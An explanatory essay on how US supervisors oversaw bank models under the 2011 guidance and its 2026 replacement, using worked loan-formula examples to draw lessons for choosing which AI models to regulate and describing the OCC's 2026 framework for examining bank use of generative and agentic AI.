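# Lessons for AI oversight from supervising every model a bank uses

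## What a bank model is, and three ways to choose which models to oversee

Model risk management is the system by which a bank lists, tests, approves, monitors and limits the quantitative models behind its decisions. US supervisors gave it its modern form in April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted that guidance in 2017. On April 17, 2026, the OCC announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* that all three agencies had replaced the 2011 text with new guidance. For those fifteen years, supervisors expected a bank to know of every model it used, to have each one checked by people who had not built it, and to put the most effort into the models whose results mattered most.

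A loan formula and a large language model have little in common as technology, but anyone who wants to oversee either must first decide which systems to cover. Most laws on advanced AI select models by the computing power used to train them or by what tests show they can do. Banking has long experience with a third approach, which is to oversee every model a bank uses.

### What banks use models for

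Lending is the most familiar use. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for examiners that the agency withdrew in 2026, banks use models at every stage of a loan, from marketing and underwriting (deciding whether to lend) through pricing and valuing collateral to monitoring the whole portfolio. They also use models to value trades, detect fraud and money laundering, and estimate how much to set aside for loans that will go bad. Some of these don't look like models. The FDIC noted in its article *Model Governance* (2005) that many banks calculated their loan-loss allowance on spreadsheets, whose output fed directly into the published accounts.

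The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model broadly, as any method or system that uses theories or techniques from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn data into a numerical estimate. A model has an input part, a processing part, and a reporting part that puts the estimate into a form the business can use. Expert judgement may supply the inputs, as long as the output is a number. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has a narrower definition, which covers only "complex" methods and leaves out simple arithmetic and generative AI.

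An invented example makes this concrete. A bank predicts whether an applicant will default from two facts: the share of income that goes on debt payments, and the number of payments the applicant missed in the past year. It computes a score,

z = −4 + 3 × (debt share) + 0.8 × (missed payments),

and turns the score into a probability of default with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). An applicant who spends 40 percent of income on debt and has missed one payment gets a score of −2 and a probability of about 12 percent. Without the missed payment the probability falls to about 6 percent. If the bank refuses everyone above 10 percent, that one payment costs the applicant the loan. The whole model would fit on an index card, and it could decide thousands of applications a year.

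Whether such a model is good depends on what the bank uses it for. The OCC handbook distinguishes a model's ability to rank borrowers from its ability to predict what they will do. If every borrower were twice as likely to default as it estimated, the model would still rank them correctly, but the bank would misprice its loans.

### Model risk

Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated errors and misuse as its two main sources.

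A model can be wrong because of poor data, a mistaken theory, a shortcut in the calculation or a bug in the code. If the bank in the example estimated its three numbers from years of rising employment, they will understate defaults in a recession.

A sound model can also do harm when it is used for something it wasn't designed for. Suppose the formula works well for car loans and the bank starts using it for loans to small businesses. The mathematics is still sound, but it may not suit these borrowers, and testing the formula only on car loans would not reveal the problem. A similar mismatch can arise without anyone deciding to use the formula differently, because customers and markets can change while the formula stays the same.

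Models also depend on one another. A bank's estimate of its trading risk uses the current value of its trades, which often comes from a separate pricing model, so an error in the pricing model passes into the risk estimate. Under the 2011 guidance, banks should therefore consider model risk in aggregate as well as for each model.

How closely a bank should check a model depends on the model's materiality. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve bases materiality on the model's purpose and on its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's business decisions. A model used to manage financial risk or meet a regulatory requirement generally ranks above one used for neither. The guidance treats mathematical difficulty separately, as part of the model's inherent risk, so the index-card formula would rank high on materiality if a large loan book depended on it.

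The consequences in question are mainly those for the bank. The 2011 text listed financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation, and the 2026 text refers only to adverse financial consequences. A formula that wrongly refused loans to thousands of creditworthy people could harm them greatly but the bank only a little. The 2021 handbook did direct examiners to discrimination in lending, but largely as a legal and reputational risk to the bank. Anyone who applies this method to AI will have to decide whose losses to count.

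### Capital, risk-weighted assets and value-at-risk

Some models matter because they help determine how much capital a bank must have to absorb losses. Capital is roughly the owners' stake, or the value of what the bank holds minus what it owes. A bank with $100 million of assets and $92 million of deposits and other debts has $8 million of capital. If $5 million of its loans become worthless, the owners bear the loss and the bank can still pay its depositors, but if $9 million become worthless, the bank owes more than it has. A capital requirement is a minimum level of capital, which regulators express as a ratio of capital to assets.

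Many of these ratios use risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky assets count for more than safe ones. *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a Congressional Research Service primer for the US Congress, contrasts Treasury bonds with a portfolio of subprime mortgages. Suppose that government bonds have a weight of zero and business loans a weight of 100 percent. A bank with $100 million of each then has $100 million of risk-weighted assets, and an 8 percent capital requirement comes to $8 million.

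The risk weights can be badly off. According to the Congressional Research Service, banks held highly rated mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 crisis partly because they expected higher returns than on other assets with the same weight. The securities then suffered unexpectedly large losses. As a backstop, regulators use the leverage ratio, a cruder measure that compares capital with total assets regardless of their risk.

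The largest US banks have had to calculate risk-weighted assets using two methods in parallel. In March 2026 regulators proposed replacing them with a single method, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A bank whose own model feeds such a calculation has an incentive to estimate risk as low, because a lower estimate reduces its capital requirement.

The standard measure of risk for assets that a bank trades from day to day is value-at-risk, or VaR. *Subpart F—Risk-Weighted Assets—Market Risk* (2013), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines VaR as an estimate of the most that a set of positions could lose from market movements over a fixed period, within a stated confidence interval. The rule requires banks to calculate it daily, at 99 percent confidence, for a period of ten business days. If the result is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than that in about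 one such period in a hundred, but VaR doesn't measure how much more.

VaR is unusually easy to test. In back-testing, a bank compares a model's forecasts with what happened, using data that its builders did not use. Losses should exceed a one-day 99 percent VaR on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Ten such days would suggest that the model understates risk, and several close together would be a bad sign even if the yearly count were normal. By contrast, the OCC observed that many systems for detecting money laundering cannot be back-tested, because nobody knows how much suspicious activity there was.

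### Who does the checking

A bank lists its models in a model inventory and arranges their validation, in which people with no stake in a model's approval check it before and during use. The FDIC wrote in 2005 that "Examiners do not validate bank models; validation is the responsibility of the bank." Government examiners review only some of the models, usually in a line of business where model use is vital or increasing. They read the validation reports, look at who did the work and ask whether management acted on the findings. The FDIC compared this with loan reviews, in which examiners go back to original documents to see whether the bank underwrote a loan properly.

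Twenty years later the approach was much the same. Under the procedures in the FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), examiners check a sample of the bank's practice against its written policies. If they find a model in use that is missing from the inventory, they must assess the bank's reasons for leaving it out. The agency does not expect them to follow every procedure at every bank.

With few exceptions, "supervising every model" means that the bank oversees all its models and the supervisor tests how well it does so. One important exception is the models used to calculate the capital requirement for market risk. A bank with a large trading business must get the OCC's written approval before it uses an internal model for this purpose. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it must also tell the OCC promptly when it plans to extend an approved model to a new type of product or makes a material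 change to the model's assumptions, and the OCC can withdraw its approval. The bank itself must still validate the model.

### Three rules for choosing AI models

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, compares ways a law could decide which AI developers and models to cover. It advises against using general measures of the developer, such as its number of employees, because small companies can build influential and risky models. The remaining options are the cost of training, the properties of the finished model, and its impact in use.

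A consequence-based scope selects systems by the harm their failure or misuse could do. Bank supervision used a version of this in which each bank listed the models it used and worked out what depended on each one.

A compute threshold applies to models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a decimal point. The count is the total for all of training and doesn't depend on how fast the computers ran. Lawmakers who use such a threshold treat the total as a stand-in for what the model can do or how much damage it might cause.

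A capability threshold applies once tests show that a model can perform a specified dangerous task, such as finding software vulnerabilities that would help an attacker. It tracks the danger more closely, but it requires a test that people trust.

The three ways also differ in when they can be used. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. Test results require a finished model, and effects on the public can be observed only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a law can hardly expect a developer to take particular care over training data if the developer learns only after release that the law applies.

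We can consider two systems under these rules, the loan formula and a frontier model that its developer has finished training but not released. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time.

Fitting the formula's three numbers to the records of 100,000 past loans takes under a billion (10⁹) operations. The European Union's AI Act has a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, at least ten million billion times higher. The formula would fall below any plausible compute threshold for advanced AI, and it would pass any test for dangerous capabilities. A bank would still rank it near the top of its model inventory, because the loan book depends on it.

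The results reverse for the frontier model. Its training compute may well have put it over a threshold before anyone used it, and tests may show that it can help with a cyberattack. A list of models in business use would not include it, since no business uses it yet. The bank rules do cover some models that are not yet in use. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to the 2011 guidance, says the inventory should include models "under development for implementation". That phrase assumes a planned use, but a general-purpose model may be finished before anyone has decided what it is for. An inventory of internal uses could include the model if the developer's own staff already worked with it.

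| Rule | Loan formula in use | Frontier model before release |
|---|---|---|
| List of models in business use | Covered | Missed, unless the list includes planned or internal uses |
| Compute threshold | Missed | Covered if training passed the set amount |
| Capability threshold | Missed | Covered if tests find the specified ability |

A consequence-based rule could still cover the second system if it were based on what the model might do as well as what a business now does with it. Someone would then have to judge the consequences before the model was in use, and would probably fall back on capability tests or compute. Thresholds could cover the loan formula only if lawmakers set them so low that they covered almost all software.

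A law could use both kinds of rule, and the example gives some reason to do so, but it doesn't show whether the wider rule is worth the effort. That depends on whether fifteen years of listing and checking every model made banks' models more reliable or their failures less harmful, and whether the same work would help as much with AI systems whose uses are harder to list and whose errors are harder to score.

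## What the 2011 US guidance asked of every bank model

### From checking models to managing them

US supervisors were writing about bank models well before 2011, at first mainly about how to check them. In 1996 an amendment to the Basel capital accord, the international agreement on bank capital, allowed banks to use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. *Model Risk and the Great Financial Crisis* (Brown, McGourty and Schuermann, 2015) notes that the amendment never mentions "model risk". Banks began to set up independent validation units around the same time. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) lists problems examiners had recently found, including banks that applied a scoring formula to products or regions it wasn't developed for, and staff who overruled the formula too often.

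The OCC's *Risk Modeling* (2000), a bulletin to all national banks, gave general guidance on validation. A bank could validate a model by having an independent person review its logic, by comparing it with other models, or by comparing its predictions with later events. The OCC also wanted each bank to keep a catalogue of its models and to have internal auditors verify that no model went into use without the validation unit's approval. In 2005 the FDIC still called this bulletin the primary source of formal guidance on the subject.

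Despite the bulletin, banks relied on bad models before the crisis of 2007–09. Many used the Gaussian copula, a formula for the chance that many loans default together, to value securities backed by pools of loans. The formula treated the correlation between defaults as constant. According to a 2009 *Wired* article that Brown and colleagues quote, investment banks regularly asked the Stanford finance professor Darrell Duffie to explain the formula, and he warned them every time that it was unsuitable for valuation or risk management. These banks would have learned little from another test. They needed someone with the standing to limit how they used the formula.

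Banks' estimates of economic capital failed too. Economic capital is the amount a bank calculates it needs to survive all but the most extreme year, and banks typically aimed for about a 0.05 percent chance of failure in a year, or one in 2,000. Brown and colleagues report that, of 16 financial institutions that had published such estimates, four lost at least one and a half times the estimated amount in their worst year of the crisis. The four cases are not independent, because a single crisis hit all 16 institutions at once, but under the models, losses on that scale were nearly impossible. Supervisors had never put these models through a standard formal review, because banks used them for internal purposes.

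The joint guidance of April 2011 replaced the bulletin of 2000. According to the OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011), which introduced the new text to national banks, validation remained central, but the guidance now also covered how banks develop, use and govern their models. The OCC credited a decade of supervisory experience and industry practice. Brown and colleagues plausibly connect the guidance to the crisis, though neither agency mentioned it.

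The guidance applied widely because it defined a model broadly, including even a formula that turned loan officers' grades of applicants' characters into a probability. The definition excluded methods with purely qualitative results, although the Federal Reserve and OCC still wanted banks to control those rigorously. For models, they expected banks to validate the inputs, the processing and the reports. A report can mislead even when the calculation is correct. The OCC had observed in 2000 that decision makers often mistake a model's risk estimate for the worst case.

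### A loan formula before its first use

The loan formula from the previous section estimates an applicant's probability of default from their debt share and missed payments. The bank refuses anyone above 10 percent. Suppose the bank now wants to use the formula for car loans.

The developers would first write down the model's purpose, such as estimating the chance that an applicant for a car loan of up to $40,000 will default within two years. Everyone who later checks the model needs this statement, because they can only judge how well it works for a particular purpose. The OCC warned in 1997 that it might be unsafe to score applicants for $1 million loans with a model built for business loans under $250,000.

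Next the developers show that their data suit the purpose. This is hard because a scoring model learns from loans made two or three years earlier, and the economy and the bank's customers may have changed since then. They also test the formula under a range of conditions, including extreme inputs, to find where it stops working. For example, the bank knows least about applicants who have never borrowed, but the formula rates them as the safest. They have no debt payments and no missed payments, so it gives them the lowest probability it can produce, about 1.8 percent.

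The formula then goes to the validators, who did not build it and will not use it. Before the model is first used, they mostly assess what the Federal Reserve and OCC called conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of the model's design and of the evidence behind it. They read the developers' documents, question the choice of variables, compare the approach with alternatives and run their own tests, including sensitivity analysis, in which they change an input or assumption slightly and see how much the result changes. For an applicant with one missed payment, raising the debt share from 40 to 50 percent raises the probability of default from 12 to 15 percent, which seems reasonable.

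Other models are far more sensitive to their assumptions. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed in 1998, held corporate bonds and bet against Treasury bonds to offset the risk. Brown and colleagues repeat a calculation by the economist Philippe Jorion for a typical trade of this kind. The fund assumed a correlation of about 96 percent between the two positions, which gave a monthly volatility of 8.1 percent. At a correlation of 90 percent, the volatility would have been 13.6 percent, and at 85 percent, 19.2 percent. The actual correlation had been as low as 75 percent in 1992. Testing lower correlations would have shown how much the volatility estimate depended on that one assumption.

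Validators could restrict a model's use as well as approve or reject it. The validators of the loan formula, for example, might approve it only for applicants with a credit history and send everyone else to a loan officer. Slides from an OCC workshop, *Validation of Credit Rating and Scoring Models*, describe validation as "Not a 'pass-fail' test". Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that found significant deficiencies in a model should not use it, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed. If the model was beyond repair, the bank should reject it.

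The Federal Reserve and OCC also let a bank use a model when it could not complete the necessary validation in advance, for instance because a new product had produced too little data. The bank had to record the gap, tell users and senior managers about it, and add other controls. Risk-control staff could also grant temporary exceptions to the usual procedures, subject to safeguards such as a deadline for finishing the work. These provisions were practical, but they meant that validation before use was never an absolute requirement.

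### The formula in use

Ongoing monitoring begins once the bank starts lending with the formula. It includes process verification, which checks that the data still arrive correctly and that only approved people can change the code. The OCC had explained in 2000 that changes to a model need watching because a modest adjustment to the assumed volatility of interest rates can make a bank's exposure look much smaller, and senior managers are unlikely to notice.

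Monitoring also includes benchmarking, which means comparing a model's inputs and results with those of another model or data source. The bank might score the same applicants with a credit bureau's model. If the results differ, someone should find out why, although the error could be in the benchmark. If they agree, that is only limited evidence that the bank's model is right, because two models built on similar data can make the same mistake.

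Another source of evidence is overrides, in which staff ignore, alter or reverse a model's result. Suppose 1,000 people apply for car loans and 700 of them pass the formula's cutoff, but loan officers refuse 35 of the 700. Under the definitions the OCC recommended in 1997, the high-side override rate is 35 out of 700, or 5 percent. If the officers also approve 45 of the 300 applicants who failed, the low-side rate is 15 percent. The OCC wanted banks to record the reason for each override, whether it was a bank policy, information the model lacked or a "gut feeling". It objected when banks left borderline scores out of the count.

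The bank can later see whether the 45 extra loans were repaid. If those borrowers repay as reliably as the ones the formula approved, the officers probably know something that the formula leaves out. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a sign that a model might need rebuilding. But the evidence is one-sided, because the bank will never learn whether the 35 people it refused would have repaid.

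The guidance's third element of validation is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's estimates with what happened. Back-testing is one form of it. For loans, according to the OCC, a borrower's creditworthiness may not become apparent for 18 to 24 months. Until then, the bank has to rely on earlier signals, such as whether current applicants resemble those in the original data.

When the results arrive, they can point to different problems. Suppose there used to be 60 good loans for every bad one at a given score and now there are 30, and the odds have halved at every other score too. The formula still ranks borrowers correctly, and the bank can repair it by raising the constant in the score from −4 to about −3.3. An applicant with a 40 percent debt share and no missed payments then goes from a 6 percent probability of default to 11 percent, and the bank refuses the loan. If the odds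 have instead become similar at high and low scores, the formula is losing its ability to distinguish good borrowers from bad ones, and changing the constant won't fix that.

The OCC described several responses to a decline in performance. A bank could move its cutoff, lend to a narrower group, or buy or build a new model, which might take 12 to 24 months. It could also do nothing if it had good reason to think the change was small and would soon pass.

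The Federal Reserve and OCC expected a bank to review each model at least once a year, checking whether it was working as intended and whether the existing checks were sufficient. The review could be brief and simply confirm earlier work. The agencies called full revalidation at some fixed interval "generally good practice" but did not set the interval. The distinction between review and revalidation was apparently easy to miss, because in 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate models annually.

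The agencies asked banks to validate a model again before putting a material change into effect. If the developers added the applicant's time in their current job as a third input, the bank should test the old and new versions against the same outcomes. If the new version did no better, it probably needed more work before it replaced the old one. The agencies wrote little about retiring models, except that a retired model should stay in the inventory for a time. They gave no reason, but loans that the bank approved with an old formula can remain on its books for years.

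### Who could challenge a model

All these checks depend on people who are willing and able to object. The Federal Reserve and OCC made effective challenge a guiding principle, which they defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They said it required incentives, competence and influence.

The agencies wanted validators kept separate from developers because of incentives, and suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. They did not think criticism from a model's users was enough, since users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on the number of car loans will complain if the model refuses too many people, but probably not if it approves too many.

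Competence meant knowing the business as well as statistics. Influence came from explicit authority and the support of senior managers. The agencies sensibly proposed judging it by whether the bank had a record of changing models, or their use, because of validation. Titles and reporting lines are easier to observe but are weaker evidence of influence. Brown and colleagues informally surveyed about two dozen large banks and found that around half the heads of model risk management reported directly to the chief risk officer.

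The agencies let developers do some of the validation work if an independent person reviewed it critically and carried out further tests. The 2021 OCC handbook warned that developers and validators often have similar skills and may consult one another so freely that validators lose their independence.

As a further safeguard, the guidance asked internal auditors to check whether the inventory was complete, whether validations happened on time and whether staff observed the limits on each model's use. Auditors also assessed the validators' objectivity, competence and standing, but were not supposed to repeat the validation itself. An auditor who had helped to validate models could not take part in judging the overall system.

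### The inventory and the models behind it

The 2000 bulletin called only for a catalogue of models and their applications. Under the 2011 guidance, one designated party at each bank should maintain a firm-wide inventory that included models under development for implementation and recently retired models. Any variation of a model that needed its own validation should have its own entry. The table shows what an entry for the loan formula might contain, using fields from the guidance and invented details.

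| Field | Entry for the loan formula |
|---|---|
| Purpose and product | Estimate the probability of default on car loans up to $40,000 |
| Actual use | Approves or refuses about 1,000 applications a month |
| Restrictions | Not for applicants without a credit history |
| Inputs and sources | Debt share from the application form; missed payments from a credit bureau |
| Outputs and their use | Probability of default, for loan decisions and the loan-loss allowance model |
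| Condition | Working properly; last updated in January 2019 |
| Exceptions to policy | None |
| People responsible | Names of the developer and the validator |
| Validation | Completed in March 2019; next planned for March 2021 |
| Expected to remain valid until | March 2021 |

The OCC handbook suggested further fields, including the model's version, risk level and known problems, and whether the bank had built or bought it.

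The entries for inputs and outputs matter most for aggregate risk, the combined risk from all of a bank's models. In this example, the formula's estimates also feed the model that calculates how much to set aside for bad loans. If the formula understates defaults, the bank will make too many bad loans and set aside too little to cover them. Models may also share data, methods or assumptions, so they can fail together even if none feeds another. Ten models that all assume low unemployment could each pass their own validation and then fail in the same recession.

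An inventory that records these connections lets a bank trace an error from one model to the next. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted boards of directors to receive regular reports on significant model risk, both from individual models and in the aggregate. They gave no formula for calculating the aggregate, and it is unclear what units it would be measured in.

### Models bought from vendors

Many banks buy models, and the seller may refuse to reveal how they work. In 2000 the OCC rejected the idea that such models need no checking because they have "met the market test". It reported that banks that validated vendor models properly often found material processing errors.

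The 2011 guidance applied the same principles to a purchased model as to one built in-house. A bank should ask the vendor how it had developed and tested the product, and where the product might not work well. If the vendor withheld the code, the bank could vary the inputs and compare the results with those of other models. It also had to check that the vendor's data was representative of its own customers and to track the model's performance on its own loans. The bank should have a contingency plan and as much in-house knowledge of the product as possible, in case the vendor went out of business or ended the contract.

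The guidance asked banks to validate the models they used, even those built by other companies, because a model's validity depends on how it is used. A vendor can show that its model predicts defaults across the country, but only the bank can find out whether it does so for the bank's own customers.

### Every model, with unequal effort

Validation on this scale took a lot of staff time. Brown and colleagues report that a large US bank commonly built 50 to 150 models just for the Federal Reserve's annual stress test, which examines whether banks could withstand a severe recession. Each took four to eight weeks to validate. One person validating 100 such models at six weeks each would need more than eleven years. At some banks, the staff who managed model risk were becoming almost as numerous as the staff who built models.

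Banks could feasibly cover every model because the effort could vary with each model's materiality. The loan formula might receive months of attention, while a model that predicted how much cash to load into ATMs might have a short inventory entry, a basic check and a brief annual review. The Federal Reserve and OCC also accepted that a small bank with a few moderately complex models could do much less than a large bank.

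The minor model still had an entry and a review, whereas a compute or capability threshold leaves out everything below it. If the bank started using its ATM forecasts to decide how much cash to hold across the whole business, someone could notice at the annual review and raise the model's rating.

The approach relied heavily on the bank's own judgement. The agencies set no numerical tiers, and many banks devised their own ratings to decide how often and how thoroughly to validate each model. A bank had to rate each model, at least provisionally, before examining it closely, so it could underrate a dangerous model and then never look hard enough to discover the mistake.

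The bank also decided what counted as a model. The OCC handbook distinguished models from simpler quantitative tools, such as spreadsheets that only add up figures, and allowed much lighter controls for tools. A manager who wanted to avoid a validation therefore had a reason to call a model a tool. But the handbook also described an inventory of all quantitative tools as typical of sound risk management, and an auditor could use such a list to find misclassified models.

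### Expectations without the force of law

The Federal Reserve intended the guidance for banks and their supervisors, and told banks to make their internal policies consistent with its principles. That gave the guidance weight in an examination, but it was not a regulation. The agencies said so in April 2021 in a joint statement on models for detecting money laundering, the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021). The ABA Banking Journal (2021) reported their position that the 2011 guidance lacked the force of law and that they required no specific framework for managing model risk. They replaced the guidance in 2026.

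The guidance is good evidence of what supervisors asked for but weak evidence of what banks did. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote in 2011 that many of the practices they described were already common in the industry, but they gave no figures. A bank could adopt every recommended policy and still leave half its models out of its inventory, or have validators who had never stopped a model from going into use.

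## How the rules changed by 2026, and where they leave generative AI

In April 2026, US supervisors issued guidance that kept most of the 2011 method but applied it to fewer models at fewer banks. The agencies still described validation, monitoring and effective challenge as sound practice and advised banks to consider how several models might fail together. But they narrowed the definition of a model, aimed the guidance at large banks, allowed much lighter treatment of minor models and left out generative AI.

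### The two texts compared

| Point | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, with allowance for size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that uses theory to turn data into estimates | Only "complex" methods; no simple arithmetic, and no fixed rules without a theory behind them |
| Minor models | Inventory entry, lighter validation, yearly review | Identification and monitoring may be enough |
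| Model inventory | Each bank should maintain one | "Common industry practice" |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Ignoring the guidance | No force of law, as the agencies confirmed in 2021 | No supervisory criticism for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

The Federal Reserve originally applied the guidance "as appropriate" to every bank it supervised, according to the San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). In 2026 it reasoned that banks with $30 billion or less in assets typically have internal controls that suit their size and risks. It made an exception for those with many or complex models, or with business outside traditional community banking. A $5 billion bank that uses its own scoring models to lend nationwide through an app might still be covered.

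The agencies did not define "complex". The loan formula from the earlier sections rests on statistical theory, so it is more than simple arithmetic, but it has only two inputs. A bank could argue either way. If the formula is not complex, it is excluded before anyone considers its materiality.

Many of the loan-loss spreadsheets that worried the FDIC in 2005 would probably now fall outside the definition too, as would a rule that blocks any payment above $10,000 to a new account, unless the rule is based on statistical, economic or financial theory. The consultancy Charles River Associates suggested in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) that the definition might also exclude k-means clustering, a machine-learning technique that banks use to sort customers into groups. It advised banks to keep monitoring such tools anyway.

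The new guidance lets a bank limit its oversight of a model it considers immaterial to identifying it, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that would make it material. Under that minimum, the ATM model from the previous section would lose its basic check and its annual review, but someone would still have to notice if the bank began using it for bigger decisions. The bank would also still need some form of list, because it must find a model before it can call it immaterial. But it would no longer need an independent check, which might have shown that it had underrated the model.

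The agencies also stated that they would not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. This changed less than it seems, since the 2011 text had no force of law either, and the agencies based the new assurance on existing rules about the status of guidance. They can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. But an examiner who finds that nobody validated the loan formula now has to show that the gap makes the bank's lending unsafe, which is hard to do before the loans go bad.

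The agencies attributed the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. Neither the Federal Reserve's letter nor the OCC's bulletin gave figures on what the old approach had cost or prevented. CRA reported that many model risk professionals seemed to welcome the chance to concentrate on models that drive material decisions, while some worried about the treatment of AI and of models bought from vendors. CRA thought the agencies had raised their expectations for vendor models, but banks had already been asked in the 2011 text to find out how a vendor developed and tested its product.

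### Leaving out generative AI

Generative AI produces new text, images or code from patterns in its training data, and agentic AI plans and carries out tasks in several steps. The agencies excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls. Other kinds of AI, such as machine-learning models that score loan applicants, remain in scope.

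There is a reasonable case for waiting. The 2011 method suits a model with a stated purpose and a numerical result that a bank can later compare with events. A language model that summarises customer complaints makes no forecast to back-test, and its vendor may change it every few months. CRA argued that asserting that the same principles apply would be of little practical help, and that the agencies should first gather evidence on how to apply them. In American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), Chris Stanley argued that progress was too fast for definitive guidance but that banks still had to deal with the risks.

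But the exclusion applies to the technology regardless of how a bank uses it. Suppose a bank replaces its loan formula with a language model that reads each application and gives a probability of default. The guidance would no longer apply, even though the bank would be making the same decision about the same applicants and an error would cost as much. The 2011 definition would have covered the language model because its output is a numerical estimate. That definition would not have covered the complaint summaries, so the exclusion made no difference to many uses of generative AI.

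The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, conceded that the old framework fitted language models badly and was slowing careful adoption. It supported removing that framework but objected that the agencies had put nothing in its place. A bank might have an AI committee, a list of approved tools and a ban on all others, and still have no evidence that its staff obeyed the ban.

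The author was particularly concerned about agents that pass work to one another. Suppose one agent reads an applicant's payslips, a second works out what the applicant can afford and a third makes the decision. If each is right 98 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 94 percent of the time. Each agent could pass its own test even though the whole process had about three times the error rate of any single agent. The 2011 guidance had asked banks to consider dependencies between models, so the author's description of it as governing individual models is unfair.

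The article also warned banks not to read the exclusion as permission. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that the 2011 guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That finding did not make the guidance binding on banks, because the law, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, defines a rule broadly enough to include statements of policy. More practically, the article warned that examiners would still ask how a bank tests and challenges its AI, whether or not any guidance covered it.

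By June, regulators had begun raising AI in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). By October, three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced models, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The questions included whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents for cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

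State examiners received a playbook in September with questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers for AI, according to American Banker's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. Nearly all of those banks are presumably below the $30 billion threshold, so the playbook may affect more banks than the federal guidance does. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, argued in American Banker's *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already had tools for AI even though the federal agencies had stopped short of making rules.

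In April the OCC also announced that the agencies would publish a request for information "in the near future". Agencies use such requests to get public comment before they settle a policy. This one was to cover model risk management in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. It was still only a plan in May, when the law firm Orrick (2026) noted that it might inform future supervisory expectations, and in July, when CRA described it. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

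### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, without waiting for the request, the OCC issued a framework for examining banks' use of AI, along with a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, not AI that surpasses people. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance covers the rest.

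The OCC divided the framework into sixteen components and grouped them under six pillars. Some components fall under more than one pillar. The last column of the table applies them to a hypothetical agent that moves money between a customer's own accounts.

| Pillar | Components | For the transfer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | It may move up to $1,000 a day and may not pay anyone else |
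| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How many customers a fault could affect, and whether the bank could reverse the transfers |
| Control | Human review or monitoring; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Staff approve unusual transfers; nobody outside the bank can take over the agent's permissions |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human review or monitoring; performance monitoring; reporting | A named owner sees the number of transfers and complaints each day |
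| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | The bank can stop the agent and make urgent transfers by hand |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation; vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Tests with missing balances; logs from which an auditor can reconstruct each transfer |

The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, how much agency it has given the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

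Suppose the transfer agent follows one rule: when a customer's current account falls below $500, move $1,000 from savings. It treats a missing balance as zero. One morning the feed of account balances fails, and the agent moves $200 million for 200,000 customers before anyone looks. The drafting model is far harder to understand and will sometimes write nonsense, but an employee reads each draft before using it.

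The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human oversight, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A human on the loop would have helped with the faulty transfers only if that person could have seen them and stopped the agent within minutes.

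The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster lists factors a bank might consider, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how the use affects customers, how sensitive the data is and how broad the system's permissions are. The list also includes explainability, so technical features can still affect a use's tier.

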